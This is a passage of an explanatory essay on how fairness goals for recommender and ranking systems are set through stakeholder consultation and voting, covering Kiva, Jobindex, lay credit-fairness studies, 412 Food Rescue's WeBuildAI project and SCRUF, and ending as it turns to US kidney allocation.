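A borrower's request usually stays on Kiva's site for thirty days or until lenders fully fund it. The minimum contribution is $25, so one loan can have many lenders. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) report in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* that Kiva had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries by early 2026.

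Kiva recommends loans in search results, in rows of suggestions on its website and in emails to lenders who have been repaid and can lend again. Many of these recommendations are based on the lender's history, so the kinds of borrowers lenders already favor can keep appearing, while others get fewer views and may not raise the money in time.

Outside the United States, local charities and microfinance institutions, which Kiva calls lending partners, handle loan applications and repayments. Many of them pay the borrower before Kiva's lenders have funded the loan (Smith, Buhayh and colleagues, 2023, *The Many Faces of Fairness*). A change to the ranking is therefore more likely to help similar borrowers later than the borrower pictured in the loan listing.

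### Four ideas of fairness among Kiva's staff

For that study, Smith and colleagues interviewed Kiva employees from nine teams in five countries. Kiva's head of data science, who is also a co-author, suggested the first interviewees, and they suggested others. (The paper counts 23 employees. But its numbering, which runs to 23, includes a lender and a lending partner's employee whose pilot interviews the team left out, so the analysis may cover only 21.)

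The team sorted the answers into four "fairness logics" taken from moral philosophy. Consequence-based fairness aims for the greatest total benefit. Contract-based fairness gives everyone a fair chance of receiving something. Character-based fairness considers what sort of person someone is, and duty-based fairness means following the same rules every time.

These ideas can lead to different rankings. Suppose Kiva has one space left in an email and two loans to choose from. Lenders will probably fund the first loan within a day if they see it, while the second has had hardly any views. Someone who wants to see as many loans funded as possible would pick the first, and someone who wants every borrower to have a chance would pick the second. Someone who cares about consistent rules might pick whichever loan expires sooner, as long as Kiva always does so.

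Smith and colleagues acknowledge that all four logics come from Western ethics. They add that other ideas of fairness exist but that no interviewee expressed one. Kiva's borrowers, who live in 79 countries and were not interviewed, might have expressed other ideas.

*The Many Faces of Fairness* identified ideas of fairness that were too broad for Kiva to calculate. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) cites the study to make the point that interviews yield general categories, which take further steps to put into operation. The next consultation at Kiva was an attempt at some of those steps.

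### Three workshops on search results and emails

Between December 2024 and June 2025, nine employees from five departments took part in three workshops. Each workshop had two to four people and consisted of two one-hour sessions.

In the first session, participants designed search results for a new lender, about whom Kiva has no data. In the second, they designed a recommendation email for an existing lender. Each time, the researchers asked them to make the result as fair as possible for either the borrower or the lender. The participants listed everything that might matter, chose the three most important factors, discussed how to weigh them, and then described what the lender would see. Finally, they discussed how they would know whether the result was fair, and which choices would be the biggest "win" for lenders but the biggest "liability" for borrowers, or the reverse.

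The main disagreement was over how much Kiva should steer lenders. One employee asked how far Kiva should "play God" by telling people what is fair, rather than giving them filters to find the loans they think most deserving. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues call the second approach "playing the market".

But playing the market isn't neutral, because some loans have to come first on the page and lenders respond to things unrelated to need. One employee guessed that a lender shown three pictures would favor the one with a large, clear, smiling face, and said this was not really fair.

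One employee compared Kiva to a farmers' market where vendors take turns at the best stalls, and suggested giving every loan the same number of days in a good position. Another wanted the ranking to consider how soon a loan would expire. Neither suggestion specifies a demographic share, but each would produce one. Suppose women have asked for 80 of the 100 loans on the site and men for 20. Rotation would give men about 20 percent of the best positions, because its baseline is all the loans on the site. Now suppose men's loans fill more slowly, and men have asked for six of the ten loans closest to expiring. Promoting those ten would give men 60 percent of the best positions.

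Staff also saw benefits and drawbacks in personalization. One employee worried that showing lenders more of what they had funded before would trap them in an "echo chamber". Another argued that persuading more people to lend helps borrowers because more loans get funded, but accepted that Kiva can't do this without favoring some loans over others. A third suggested asking lenders at the start whether they want Kiva to choose for them or would rather search for themselves.

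### What Kiva's staff proposed to measure

Each workshop agreed on three indicators of fairness. The most popular were lender conversion, meaning how many lenders become regular users, and the funding rates of loans that are nearly fully funded or about to expire. No one could predict how improving one indicator would affect the others. One employee proposed experimenting by starting with some weights, then adjusting one to see what happens.

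Lender conversion is a weak measure of fairness to borrowers, and it is an ordinary business measure that Kiva would presumably want to raise anyway. If better-targeted emails increased the number of funded loans from 1,000 to 1,100 a week, but funded loans to one region fell from 100 to 80, conversion could improve even though borrowers in that region did worse.

Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues drew a broader set of indicators from the discussions, under three headings from research on fairness at work:

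| Type of fairness | Question | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Does Kiva present people respectfully and clearly? | Borrowers' age, gender and other characteristics; features of their photographs; depth and quality of the information given to lenders |
| Procedural | Are the rules consistent and open? | Time left, category and size of loans; share of lenders who search and share who rely on recommendations; what users think of the tools |
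| Distributive | Are the outcomes fair to each group? | Lenders' risk against borrowers' benefit; feedback on whether people think the outcome is fair |

They also suggest comparing funding rates by borrowers' demographics, region, type of loan and lending partner. This would be the easiest part for an outsider to check, but the staff set no limit on how large a gap could be. If lenders funded 90 percent of requests from one region and 70 percent from another, an auditor could report the difference but not judge whether Kiva had failed.

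The researchers left this open on purpose. They want the indicators to give departments with different priorities something to discuss, and they do not expect complete agreement. These discussions could help staff make decisions, but it is much harder to audit whether departments have discussed a number than whether they have kept it within a range.

### Who was missing at Kiva

No borrower, lender or lending partner took part in the workshops. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues chose employees because they will decide what Kiva does next, and because many work closely with one of these groups. The researchers say privacy rules kept them from getting lenders' details, and reaching borrowers around the world raised practical, language and ethical difficulties.

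These are real obstacles, but the employees spent part of their time on how to present borrowers with dignity, and borrowers are the obvious people to ask about that. The researchers suggest working through local organizations or letting people contribute remotely in their own time. They also warn that such feedback could favor whoever is loudest or has the most free time.

In an earlier study, *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) used Kiva as an example in interviews with 30 students at an American university, whose position was something like a lender's. Very few had considered whether a recommender is fair to the people it recommends, though many thought it important after a short discussion. Some saw a hidden fairness adjustment as manipulation, and several wanted to be told about it and choose whether to use it. The students were not a sample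 of Kiva's lenders, but their wish for a choice matches the employee's suggestion about asking lenders at the start. The risk, as with Pinterest's skin-tone filter, is that if most lenders turn the adjustment off, it does little for the borrowers it was meant to help.

Kiva's employees, unlike the students, can change the recommender. The researchers have shared all their findings with Kiva and, as of the 2026 paper, planned to build a dashboard that shows the indicators to its staff. The paper does not report any change to the ranking resulting from the workshops.

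### Forty interviews at Jobindex

Jobindex sells recruiting services to employers. Its recruiters search a database of more than 160,000 CVs and encourage suitable people to apply. Before they search, they get a list of candidates from a recommender that scores how well the text of each CV matches the text of the job advertisement.

*Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) draws on interviews with 10 recruiters, 16 other Jobindex employees, 9 job seekers and representatives of 5 companies. Unlike Kiva's borrowers, the people being ranked were consulted, but 26 of the 40 interviewees worked for Jobindex.

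To find job seekers, the researchers surveyed a panel of people who had agreed to hear from Jobindex. Of the 246 who replied, 74, or 30 percent, said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work. Half said they had not, and the rest did not know. Those who reported unfair treatment blamed age far more often than anything else, followed by gender. The survey can't show how common discrimination is in Denmark, since people who had experienced it may have been more likely to reply, and rejected applicants often have to guess why.

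Seven of the nine job seekers the researchers then interviewed were men, and both women were under 40. Four of the men were over 50, so older men were fairly well represented, but nobody could speak from experience about looking for work as an older woman. Companies were even harder to recruit. Most had no time or interest, and the five that agreed included two nonprofits and a public education employer.

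Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers first asked each person what fairness in hiring meant to them. They then described a search for a well-paid IT manager in which all the top results were men, and asked most interviewees about a small start-up that got fewer good candidates than a famous company. Finally, they asked how a recruiter could judge whether a list of 20 qualified candidates was fair.

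At first, most people said roughly that being fair means looking at qualifications and ignoring everything else. When they had to judge a list, they thought more about groups and compared the numbers of women and men. Kaya and Bogers treat this as a shift from individual to group fairness. The interview may have contributed to the shift, because after the first question the researchers read out their own definition, which was about systems that perform differently for different groups.

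### Where the Jobindex interviewees disagreed

Interviewees disagreed most sharply over how many women, or members of any other group, a fair list should contain. Seven, from all four kinds of interviewee, wanted the list to reflect the available candidates. A job seeker pointed out that a shortlist of nurses split equally between men and women would have too many men. Only one interviewee, also a job seeker, fully supported equal quotas. A company representative thought them necessary in some fields, while two other job seekers said they could be unfair. Four of the nine job seekers wanted a diverse list, meaning a mix of ages, genders or countries of origin, but gave no exact shares.

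One interviewee gave the example of 25 qualified people, five of them women. If a recruiter contacts ten people in proportion to that pool, two will be women and eight men, so every qualified person has a 40 percent chance. An equal quota would require five of each, so the recruiter would contact all the women but only a quarter of the men. Either result, or one in between, could satisfy the request for a diverse list.

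Most interviewees who mentioned a baseline thus preferred something close to the one LinkedIn chose without consulting job seekers. This gives LinkedIn's choice some support, but only from a few people in another country, several of whom worked in recruitment.

Interviewees also disagreed about what counts as a qualification. Some job seekers wanted recruiters to consider only whether someone could do the job. A sales manager wanted personality to count too, and another sales employee and a company representative wanted to count how well a person would fit in. Staff who dealt with customers said some companies did not want new graduates or people close to retirement, and some did not want women who had small children or might take maternity leave.

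The definition of "qualified" determines the baseline. Suppose 30 people can do a job and ten of them are over 50. If the employer rules out eight of those ten as a poor fit for a young team, the pool shrinks to 22 people, only two of them over 50. A list of 11 with one person over 50 would then match the pool exactly, although people over 50 were a third of those who could do the job. Age was the most common complaint in the survey, and comparing lists with a target based on this pool would not reveal that older candidates had been excluded.

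Jobindex's customers also had a complaint. A sales manager thought that recruiters might work harder for a big brand than for a small company that would probably buy only a few times. Recruiters and job seekers might both see this as less serious than age discrimination, and Kaya and Bogers say they do not consider the harms alike. But addressing either concern leaves the same recruiters less time for the other.

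### How the answers became metrics

Kaya and Bogers matched what people asked for to existing measures in the research literature. For each measure, the last column of the table lists something it leaves out.

| Request | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The list should reflect the qualified candidates | Conditional demographic parity: equally qualified groups have an equal chance of selection | Whether the definition of "qualified" is fair |
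| Good candidates should not be stuck on page two | Skew, which compares the top of the list with the pool | Whether the recruiter is too tired to read even the first page properly |
| The list should be diverse | Category-based diversity: how mixed the list is by age, gender and so on | Whether the candidate would add something new to the team |
| The system should reach more job seekers | Coverage: the share of job seekers it ever recommends | Whether the jobs suit them |
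| Small companies should get equally good candidates | The gap between large and small companies in the average number of candidates contacted | How good the candidates are |

Some requests did not become metrics. Three job seekers said that fair treatment includes an explanation when a company rejects an applicant. Others wanted clear job advertisements so that people wouldn't waste time applying for unsuitable jobs. Jobindex could count how many rejected applicants get a reason, but a measure of who appears on a list cannot show that number.

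Kaya and Bogers had not yet applied the chosen measures to Jobindex's recommendations when they published. Prompted by the European Union's AI Act, they planned to build a framework for regular audits of both the recommender and the recruiters' choices. Checking recruiters' choices would be useful because a recruiter can undo a balanced list by contacting only the men on it. Until those audits happen, there is no evidence that the interviews changed who gets contacted.

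### When the people being ranked design the metrics

The Jobindex interviewees described what they wanted, and the researchers chose most of the metrics. In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) asked six content creators and seven dating-app users to design metrics themselves, in four online focus groups. They recruited the participants through open calls on social media and similar channels.

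Participants first described times when a platform had treated them unfairly. They agreed on a platform they all knew, such as Instagram or the dating app Hinge, listed goals for it and wrote a short definition of fairness. Then each person designed at least one metric by answering four questions: what data it needs, which groups to compare, what result would count as fair and what result would not be fair enough. Kiva's indicators do not specify either result.

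The complaints fell into three main categories: too little exposure, too much exposure, and too little control over or understanding of the algorithm. A representation target can address too little exposure when the problem affects a whole group. It is badly suited to complaints of too much exposure, because a target normally treats a larger share as a benefit. Someone whose dating profile appears to people they never wanted to meet would not be better off if their group got more views.

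The third complaint also made the exercise harder. One dating-app user said it was hard to tell whether the app treated her fairly without knowing how it worked. *Recommending With, Not For* points out that research on explaining recommenders mostly deals with single recommendations and rarely with explanations for the people being recommended. Those people would need to know how the system behaves overall to design a good metric.

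Nine of the 13 participants were women and 12 described themselves as at least partly White, so the groups probably missed some kinds of unfairness. None of the participants could change a platform's ranking. Smith and colleagues found that participants' preferences could conflict with each other and with the company's goals. They also warn that measuring fairness doesn't guarantee a fair outcome.

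Some complaints would be hard to measure even with the platform's help. In *It's just a robot that looks at numbers*, Alaqabawy, Satwani and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine journalists from Colorado and Texas who objected that news recommenders reward popularity over original reporting. To measure this, somebody would first have to decide which articles count as original reporting, and journalists have a stake in that decision because they compete for readers.

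### One complaint, five criteria

Even a simple and common view, such as that gender should not affect who gets on a shortlist, can be turned into several metrics that give conflicting results. Suppose 100 women and 100 men match a search, and the system shortlists the 60 women and 90 men who have not had a career break. Everyone shortlisted can do the job, but so can 20 of the 40 women left out. The other 20 women and the 10 men left out cannot.

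| What "gender should not matter" could mean | Technical name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not use gender | Fairness through unawareness | Passes |
| Changing only a person's gender would not change the decision | Counterfactual fairness, in its simplest form | Passes |
| Equal shares of women and men get on the list | Demographic parity | Fails: 60% and 90% |
| Equal shares of qualified women and men get on the list | Equal opportunity | Fails: 75% and 100% |
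| Equal shares of the women and men on the list are qualified | Outcome test | Passes: 100% and 100% |

The system passes three of the tests and fails two. A woman who lost her place because of a career break would probably say the two failed tests describe her complaint better. But if she had told an interviewer only that gender should not matter, an engineer could reasonably have chosen one of the first two tests. A system that isn't given gender data automatically passes both, no matter how much its other data favors men.

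Lay people also disagree about which people to compare. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), some participants objected to equal opportunity because it ignores unqualified people, while others saw no point in considering them.

### Lay people set the metrics and the limits

In two studies from the University of Glasgow and the technology company Fujitsu, people without AI training made the choices that experts usually make. Both studies used a model trained to rate people as good or bad credit risks, using a German dataset of 1,000 people with 20 characteristics each. Neither involved a lender that could act on the results.

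In the first, *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to choose which characteristics to protect, a metric for each one and the largest unfairness they would accept. The sessions took nearly two hours on average. The analysis includes only 26 people, because the other four thought fairness depended on which information the model used to judge whether someone could repay, and the study was about outcomes for different groups.

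Experts who use this dataset often protect only age, gender and foreign-worker status. Between them, the 26 participants chose to protect 19 of the 20 characteristics. Gender and foreign-worker status were each chosen by 21 people and age by 20, but 15 also chose the telephone entry because they thought it had nothing to do with repaying a loan. Most participants used different metrics for different characteristics.

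Participants chose counterfactual fairness most often, in 31 of 128 choices, followed by metrics they made themselves, usually by combining existing ones. Nobody chose demographic parity, which was the closest option to a representation target and uses all applicants as the baseline, so these participants might not have liked such a target for credit. Their view may not apply to search results, because a bank can approve every good applicant, but a page of 25 results may not have room for every good candidate.

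Participants mostly accepted a deviation of less than 6 percent from a perfect result. Luo and colleagues describe this as stricter than common expert limits of 10 or 20 percent, but the comparison is weak because the 20 percent limit applies to a ratio. If a bank approves 10 percent of men, it must approve at least 8 percent of women under that limit, a gap of two percentage points. A limit of six points would let it approve as few as 4 percent. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that limits for different metrics are not directly comparable.

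Strict limits would also be hard to meet on a short list. On a page of 25, each place is four percentage points, so one place would use up most of a six-point limit.

### From plain words to a formula

In the February 2026 follow-up, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues asked 18 people to explain fairness in their own words before showing them any metrics. Participants typically looked through the information the model used, thought about who might suffer from bias, and picked the characteristics that worried them. Many then decided where to draw the lines between groups. One person protected applicants under 25 and over 65, although researchers who use this dataset usually protect only the young.

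They then turned their ideas into criteria and set limits. For example, one participant wanted to protect people in unskilled jobs and chose equal opportunity, which gives this formula:

P(rated good | actually good, unskilled job) = P(rated good | actually good, other job)

Under this formula, people who are good credit risks should have the same chance of a good rating whatever their job. The formula is precise enough to test, but the test relies on the dataset's record of who was "actually good", and will miss any bias against unskilled workers in that record. Jobindex would face a greater difficulty, because nobody knows how well a candidate would have done in a job they never got.

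The 18 participants produced 47 criteria. Only 15 used an existing metric unchanged. Another 18 were about how the model should work, and ten of those said that it should not use certain information. The software could not express this common request, so the researchers programmed those criteria by hand during the sessions. Participants working alone with the same software would have had to choose a different criterion or give up.

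The participants seem to have understood the task. They later averaged 89 out of 100 on a quiz about fairness concepts, and most of their criteria went beyond the ready-made metrics. But each had about 95 minutes with researchers who could explain the metrics and write code. An operator with a million users could not offer that to everyone and would still have to combine their answers.

Luo and colleagues discuss several ways to do this. An operator could adopt the most popular metric for each characteristic and the most common limit, but that might build society's existing biases into the result. It could have people negotiate, as *EARN Fairness* proposes, but negotiations can deadlock and are hard to run with many people. Or it could try to satisfy everyone's criteria at once, which may be impossible because some of them conflict. A food charity in Pittsburgh instead let the people involved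 vote on how to rank its deliveries.

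## A food charity in Pittsburgh, where stakeholders voted on the ranking rule

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, takes calls from shops and caterers with food about to expire. It picks a local organization, such as a food pantry or a shelter, to receive each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. In the late 2010s, employees called dispatchers chose every recipient by hand. On a busy day, each handled more than 100 donations and often took the convenient option. As a result, 20 percent of the recipient organizations got 70 percent of the donations.

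The charity wanted software to suggest recipients for donated food, to save time and spread the food more evenly. But its staff were unsure how to weigh need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organization spares volunteers a long drive but leaves less for poorer areas. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project in which donors, recipients, volunteers and staff decided by vote how to balance the two.

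Nobody set a demographic target in this project, but it is relevant to the question of who should set one because the participants' answers directly became the ranking rule. At Kiva and Jobindex, somebody still had to interpret what people had said.

### From paired comparisons to a personal model

The charity recruited voters by emailing its contacts, and the researchers accepted up to eight people from each group. The voters were three employees, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteer drivers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organizations. Participants received $10 an hour.

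Lee and colleagues chose eight factors for the rule from their earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders, keeping those that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data. These were travel time, the type of food, the number of clients an organization serves, the weeks since its last donation, its donations in the past three months, and its neighborhood's poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food.

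In the first session, software invented two recipients with random values for these factors, and the participant chose which should get the donation. Each participant made 40 to 50 such choices. The researchers then fitted a model that gives every recipient a score:

score = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + …

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the weights w differ from person to person. People do not always choose consistently, so the model adds random variation to each score. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the researchers, sets the variation so that the person chooses recipient A over recipient B with probability Φ(score of A − score of B), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitting procedure searches for the weights that make the person's actual choices most likely.

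Suppose a participant's weights are −2 for travel time and +3 for poverty. A recipient with a travel time of 0.25 and a poverty rate of 0.2 scores 0.1. One with a travel time of 0.75 and a poverty rate of 0.8 scores 0.9. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that this participant would choose the poorer, more distant recipient about 79 percent of the time.

In the second session, participants wrote a rule by assigning points to each factor, and tried it on a few new pairs. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the fitted model. In the third session, a researcher showed each participant the fitted model and the written rule as graphs, without saying which was which, and went through the cases where the two disagreed with each other or with the participant's own choices. Ten participants then chose to use the fitted model, and five chose the rule they had written.

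The two methods could bring out different views in the same person. One employee's written rule favored poor neighborhoods, but the comparisons reminded her of daily operations, and the model fitted to them gave more weight to travel time. She chose the fitted model. A man from a recipient organization chose his written rule, although it matched only 76 percent of his new choices, against 90 percent for the fitted model. He thought policy should come from principles, not from case-by-case reactions. Whoever decides how participants express their views can therefore affect the result without changing how the votes are counted.

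Only 15 participants reached this check. The final rule used all 23 models, so about a third of those models came from people who had never compared a fitted model with a rule of their own.

### How much each group's vote counted

The researchers asked participants whether every group should have the same say. All but one thought a group's say should depend on its role. The researchers set the final weights by averaging the participants' answers, and divided each group's votes equally among its members.

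| Group | Votes out of 100 | Models | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 46 | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11 | 6 | 1.8 |

One employee's vote thus counted about five times as much as a vote from someone at a recipient organization. Participants gave the staff the most weight because the staff run the service and know all of it. They gave donors the least because donors are no longer involved once the food leaves the building, and the donors agreed.

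This way of sharing power is more open than any used by the companies in the earlier cases. Still, the researchers chose to take a simple average of the answers, which gave each respondent an equal say in how unequally the later votes would be weighted. A different mix of respondents could have produced different weights.

### A Borda count with four recipients

For each new donation, the software uses every participant's model to rank all the eligible recipients, then combines the rankings by Borda count. With four recipients, the first in each ranking gets 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0. The recipient with the highest total comes first in the combined ranking.

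Suppose the three voters are an employee, a manager from a recipient organization and a volunteer. The table shows the points each gives to four possible recipients. The last column multiplies those points by the weight of each voter's group, leaving out donors.

| Possible recipient | Employee (46) | Manager (24) | Volunteer (19) | Total, equal votes | Total, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
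| Shelter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | **205** |
| Food pantry | 2 | 3 | 2 | **7** | 202 |
| Senior center | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 81 |
| After-school program | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |

Two of the three voters prefer the pantry to the shelter, and the pantry wins if their votes count equally. Weighting the votes makes the shelter win, because the employee's 46 votes outnumber the other two groups' combined 43.

The researchers used Borda partly because it can tolerate errors in the votes, which are predicted by models. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that the fitted models got about 90 percent of paired comparisons right. It proves that if two options are far enough apart in their true Borda scores, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. It also proves that a large family of rules based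 on head-to-head majorities lacks this protection.

The guarantee does not cover close results like the one in the table. If the volunteer's model wrongly ranked the shelter below the after-school program, the shelter would fall to 186 points and the pantry would win. The proof also gives every voter equal weight, but when three people hold 46 percent of the votes, there are in effect fewer separate errors to cancel out.

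A small error might not matter much in practice, because the dispatcher makes the decision. The software only shows the dispatcher the top 12 organizations, with each one's Borda score and its average rank in each stakeholder group.

### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished rule on 1,760 donations the charity had handled between March and August 2018. They compared the results with the dispatchers' actual choices and with random choices among eligible recipients. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

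| | Dispatchers | Voted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the bottom half of organizations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The voted rule spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the typical trip. This evidence suggests that the dispatchers had been missing chances to improve both equity and efficiency, rather than trading equity for efficiency. Random choice spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but did not favor poorer areas.

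The comparison makes the rule look somewhat better than it would in practice. The simulation accounted for opening hours and types of food, but left out other constraints that dispatchers face, such as recipients who may not answer the phone or may turn the food down. The Gini index also counts each organization as one unit, although one participant's organization served 20 clients a month and another's served 500.

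The test also does not show how much of the improvement came from voting, because Lee and colleagues did not compare the voted rule with a simple one written without a vote. Any rule that favors nearby organizations that have not had a donation lately would spread the food more evenly, and a single programmer could write one in an afternoon.

### What participants thought, and what the charity used

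The stronger evidence for voting is its effect on participants. All of them said that the charity's concern for fairness and its inclusion of several groups made them see the rule as fairer and trust it more. Eight came to view the charity more sympathetically, some because they had found the choices hard themselves. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned that the volunteers' models varied widely and that some gave need as much weight as travel time.

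One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing from the average models that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, which mattered most to her. She still called the rule fair because everyone had helped make it. Her reaction suggests that openness can reveal disagreement as easily as it builds trust. The participants were a small group who had volunteered to take part, and they gave their views to the researchers running the project before the rule had directed any deliveries.

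412 Food Rescue may never have deployed the ranking rule its stakeholders voted on. Lee and colleagues described deployment as their next step, but Procaccia's 2026 lecture still presents only the test on historical data. The charity did adopt a simpler tool, Suggested Nonprofits, which is part of the Food Rescue Hero platform it shares with other food charities. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* (2024) traces the tool to a research partnership with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study. The tool removes organizations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are close to the donor or have gone a while without a donation. The account mentions no votes or models of participants' views. It also says that the tool does not yet use data on food insecurity, because such data are missing for some areas.

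The simpler tool seems to have helped. Ridge, a director at the platform, writes in the undated post *People Over Algorithms* that deliveries have doubled since the launch at the sites that had been getting the fewest. Some of that increase could have happened anyway, because sites picked out for unusually low counts tend to get more deliveries later, and the post gives no comparison group.

*WeBuildAI* has become a standard example of successful participation. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites it as evidence that community participation can align a system's outputs with local values, but warns that repeated consultation without tangible results wears people out. The participants' rule matched their stated values in a simulation, but the public record doesn't show that it was ever used.

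Alexandros Psomas, one of the same researchers, later helped build a food-matching platform that did go into service, in Indiana in April 2024. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes its rule. When a truck driver has a load of rejected food, the software finds the food bank nearest the start of the trip and the one nearest the end, and picks whichever has so far received less food per person served. In simulations for Indiana, drivers went on average 12 percent farther than on their best route. The researchers chose this definition of fairness themselves, without any voting, but an outsider with a delivery log and the number of people each food bank serves could check every decision. Checking a decision by the Pittsburgh rule would require all 23 models.

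### SCRUF, which combines fairness goals by voting

SCRUF (Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness) also uses voting, but its voters are fairness goals rather than models of people, as in Pittsburgh. It comes from a research group that has also worked with Kiva, the lending site whose staff later took part in the fairness workshops. Each goal has its own piece of software, called a fairness agent. One agent might promote loans to borrowers in countries that lenders neglect, and another might promote large loans.

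Aird, All and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF*, explain the two steps that take place each time a user arrives. In the first step, the system decides which agents will have a say. Each agent has a fairness score, which is 1 if recent recommendations have met its goal and lower if they have not, and a compatibility score for how much this user tends to like the items it promotes. One version holds a lottery, in which an agent's chance is proportional to

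(1 − fairness) × compatibility²

Suppose the large-loan agent has a fairness of 0.6 and a compatibility of 0.5, which gives 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The country agent has a fairness of 0.8 and a compatibility of 1, which gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The country agent's goal is closer to being met, but the agent is still twice as likely to take part because this lender is more likely to respond to its loans.

In the second step, a voting rule combines the chosen agent's ranking with the ordinary recommender's. Suppose the recommender ranks three loans X, Y, Z, and the agent moves Z, a loan from a neglected country, to the front. If the recommender has 60 percent of the vote, as in a later test, the Borda scores are 1.6 for X, 0.8 for Z and 0.6 for Y, so Z rises from third to second. Under a rule based on head-to-head majorities, Z would stay last, because the recommender would win every comparison with its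 60 percent of the vote.

The 2023 test used past data from Kiva, with 4,005 lenders and 110,371 ratings or loans. The targets were 30 percent for large loans and 20 percent for loans from the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. About 4 percent of the loans in the data were large, so the first target was more than seven times their actual share. LinkedIn's approach would have set that target at about 4 percent. The paper does not justify the 30 percent target, and SCRUF would work the same way with either target.

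Of the voting rules, Copeland's method, which counts how many head-to-head contests each loan wins, came closest to the targets, but its lists were the worst at predicting which loans lenders had funded. Borda fell in between. When every agent took part with a small weight, the recommender effectively outvoted them under the two head-to-head rules.

*Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová and colleagues, 2024) then gave each of three agents a different kind of goal: a large loan near the top of the list, better positions for loans from neglected countries, and 20 percent of all recommendations from neglected sectors. The best method on the Kiva data added a fixed bonus to the score of each protected loan. It scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a combined measure of the three goals, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Borda improved fairness the least.

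So one list can serve goals with different definitions, which is useful for an organization like Kiva whose departments disagree. The method that did best was the least like an election, but it had been among the least fair in the 2023 test. The bonuses and goals had changed between the two tests, so neither test settles which rule an operator should use. *Fair Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has yet compared voting rules systematically across different domains and sets of stakeholders.

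The researchers also set the agents' goals. Aird and colleagues call their choice of metrics "somewhat arbitrary" and say they have not yet done the full consultation that real metrics would need.

### What a vote leaves undecided

Voting lets people who disagree reach a decision without first agreeing on a definition of fairness. It also leaves a record, so an auditor with the models, weights and data could rerun any decision and see how each group had ranked the options. But the participants in Pittsburgh voted on how to choose between recipients, not on how the food should be distributed overall. An auditor could therefore confirm that the software had counted the votes correctly, but would have no agreed target to compare with a Gini index of 42.

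Someone also has to decide who may vote. The clients who eat the charity's food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organizations represented them. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers planned to include clients and recruit more widely in a later version. Organizers of weighting exercises for organ allocation similarly have to decide whether to include patients.

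The list of factors also limited what voters could choose. The researchers left out each organization's type and address because these might hint at the race, sex or age of its clients and prompt biased answers. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that nobody could vote to correct a racial gap in deliveries. A vote on a representation target would have to include the protected attribute among the factors.

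Voters may also try to skew the results in their own favor. Lee and colleagues think this is unlikely to work, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. Their argument is convincing for any single donation, but less so for traits that stay the same, such as an organization's size. A large pantry that always favors large organizations in the comparisons will gain a little every time. With 3 votes in 100 it would not gain much, but several large pantries together might gain more. SCRUF avoids the problem only because its designers assume that one organization builds all the agents and that the agents do not compete.

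The risk to small groups depends partly on the voting rule. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), which applies the SCRUF idea to job matching, notes that head-to-head rules favor the majority's choice, while Borda tends to give niche objectives a better chance. In an example from Math in Society's *What's Wrong with Borda Count?*, a city with 51 percent of the first-choice votes loses under Borda. Borda rewards options that many voters find acceptable, so it helps a minority whose first choice is the majority's second choice, but not one whose first choice the majority ranks last.

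Repetition makes this worse. Suppose 80 of 100 votes always favor one kind of recipient and 20 always favor another. If each donation could go to only one recipient of each kind, the first kind would get every donation rather than 80 percent of them. Counting the weeks since a recipient's last donation reduces this imbalance if the majority cares about that factor. SCRUF's first step addresses the imbalance more deliberately by giving a goal that keeps falling behind a better chance of influencing the next list. But it can protect a group only if someone has already written an agent for that group and given the agent a target.

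## Kidney allocation in the United States, where a ranking rule goes through public comment

When a deceased donor's kidney becomes available in the United States, software ranks the compatible patients on the national waiting list by a published formula, and hospitals get offers for their patients in that order. The National Academies put the average wait at three to five years. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a body set up under federal law, writes the formula.

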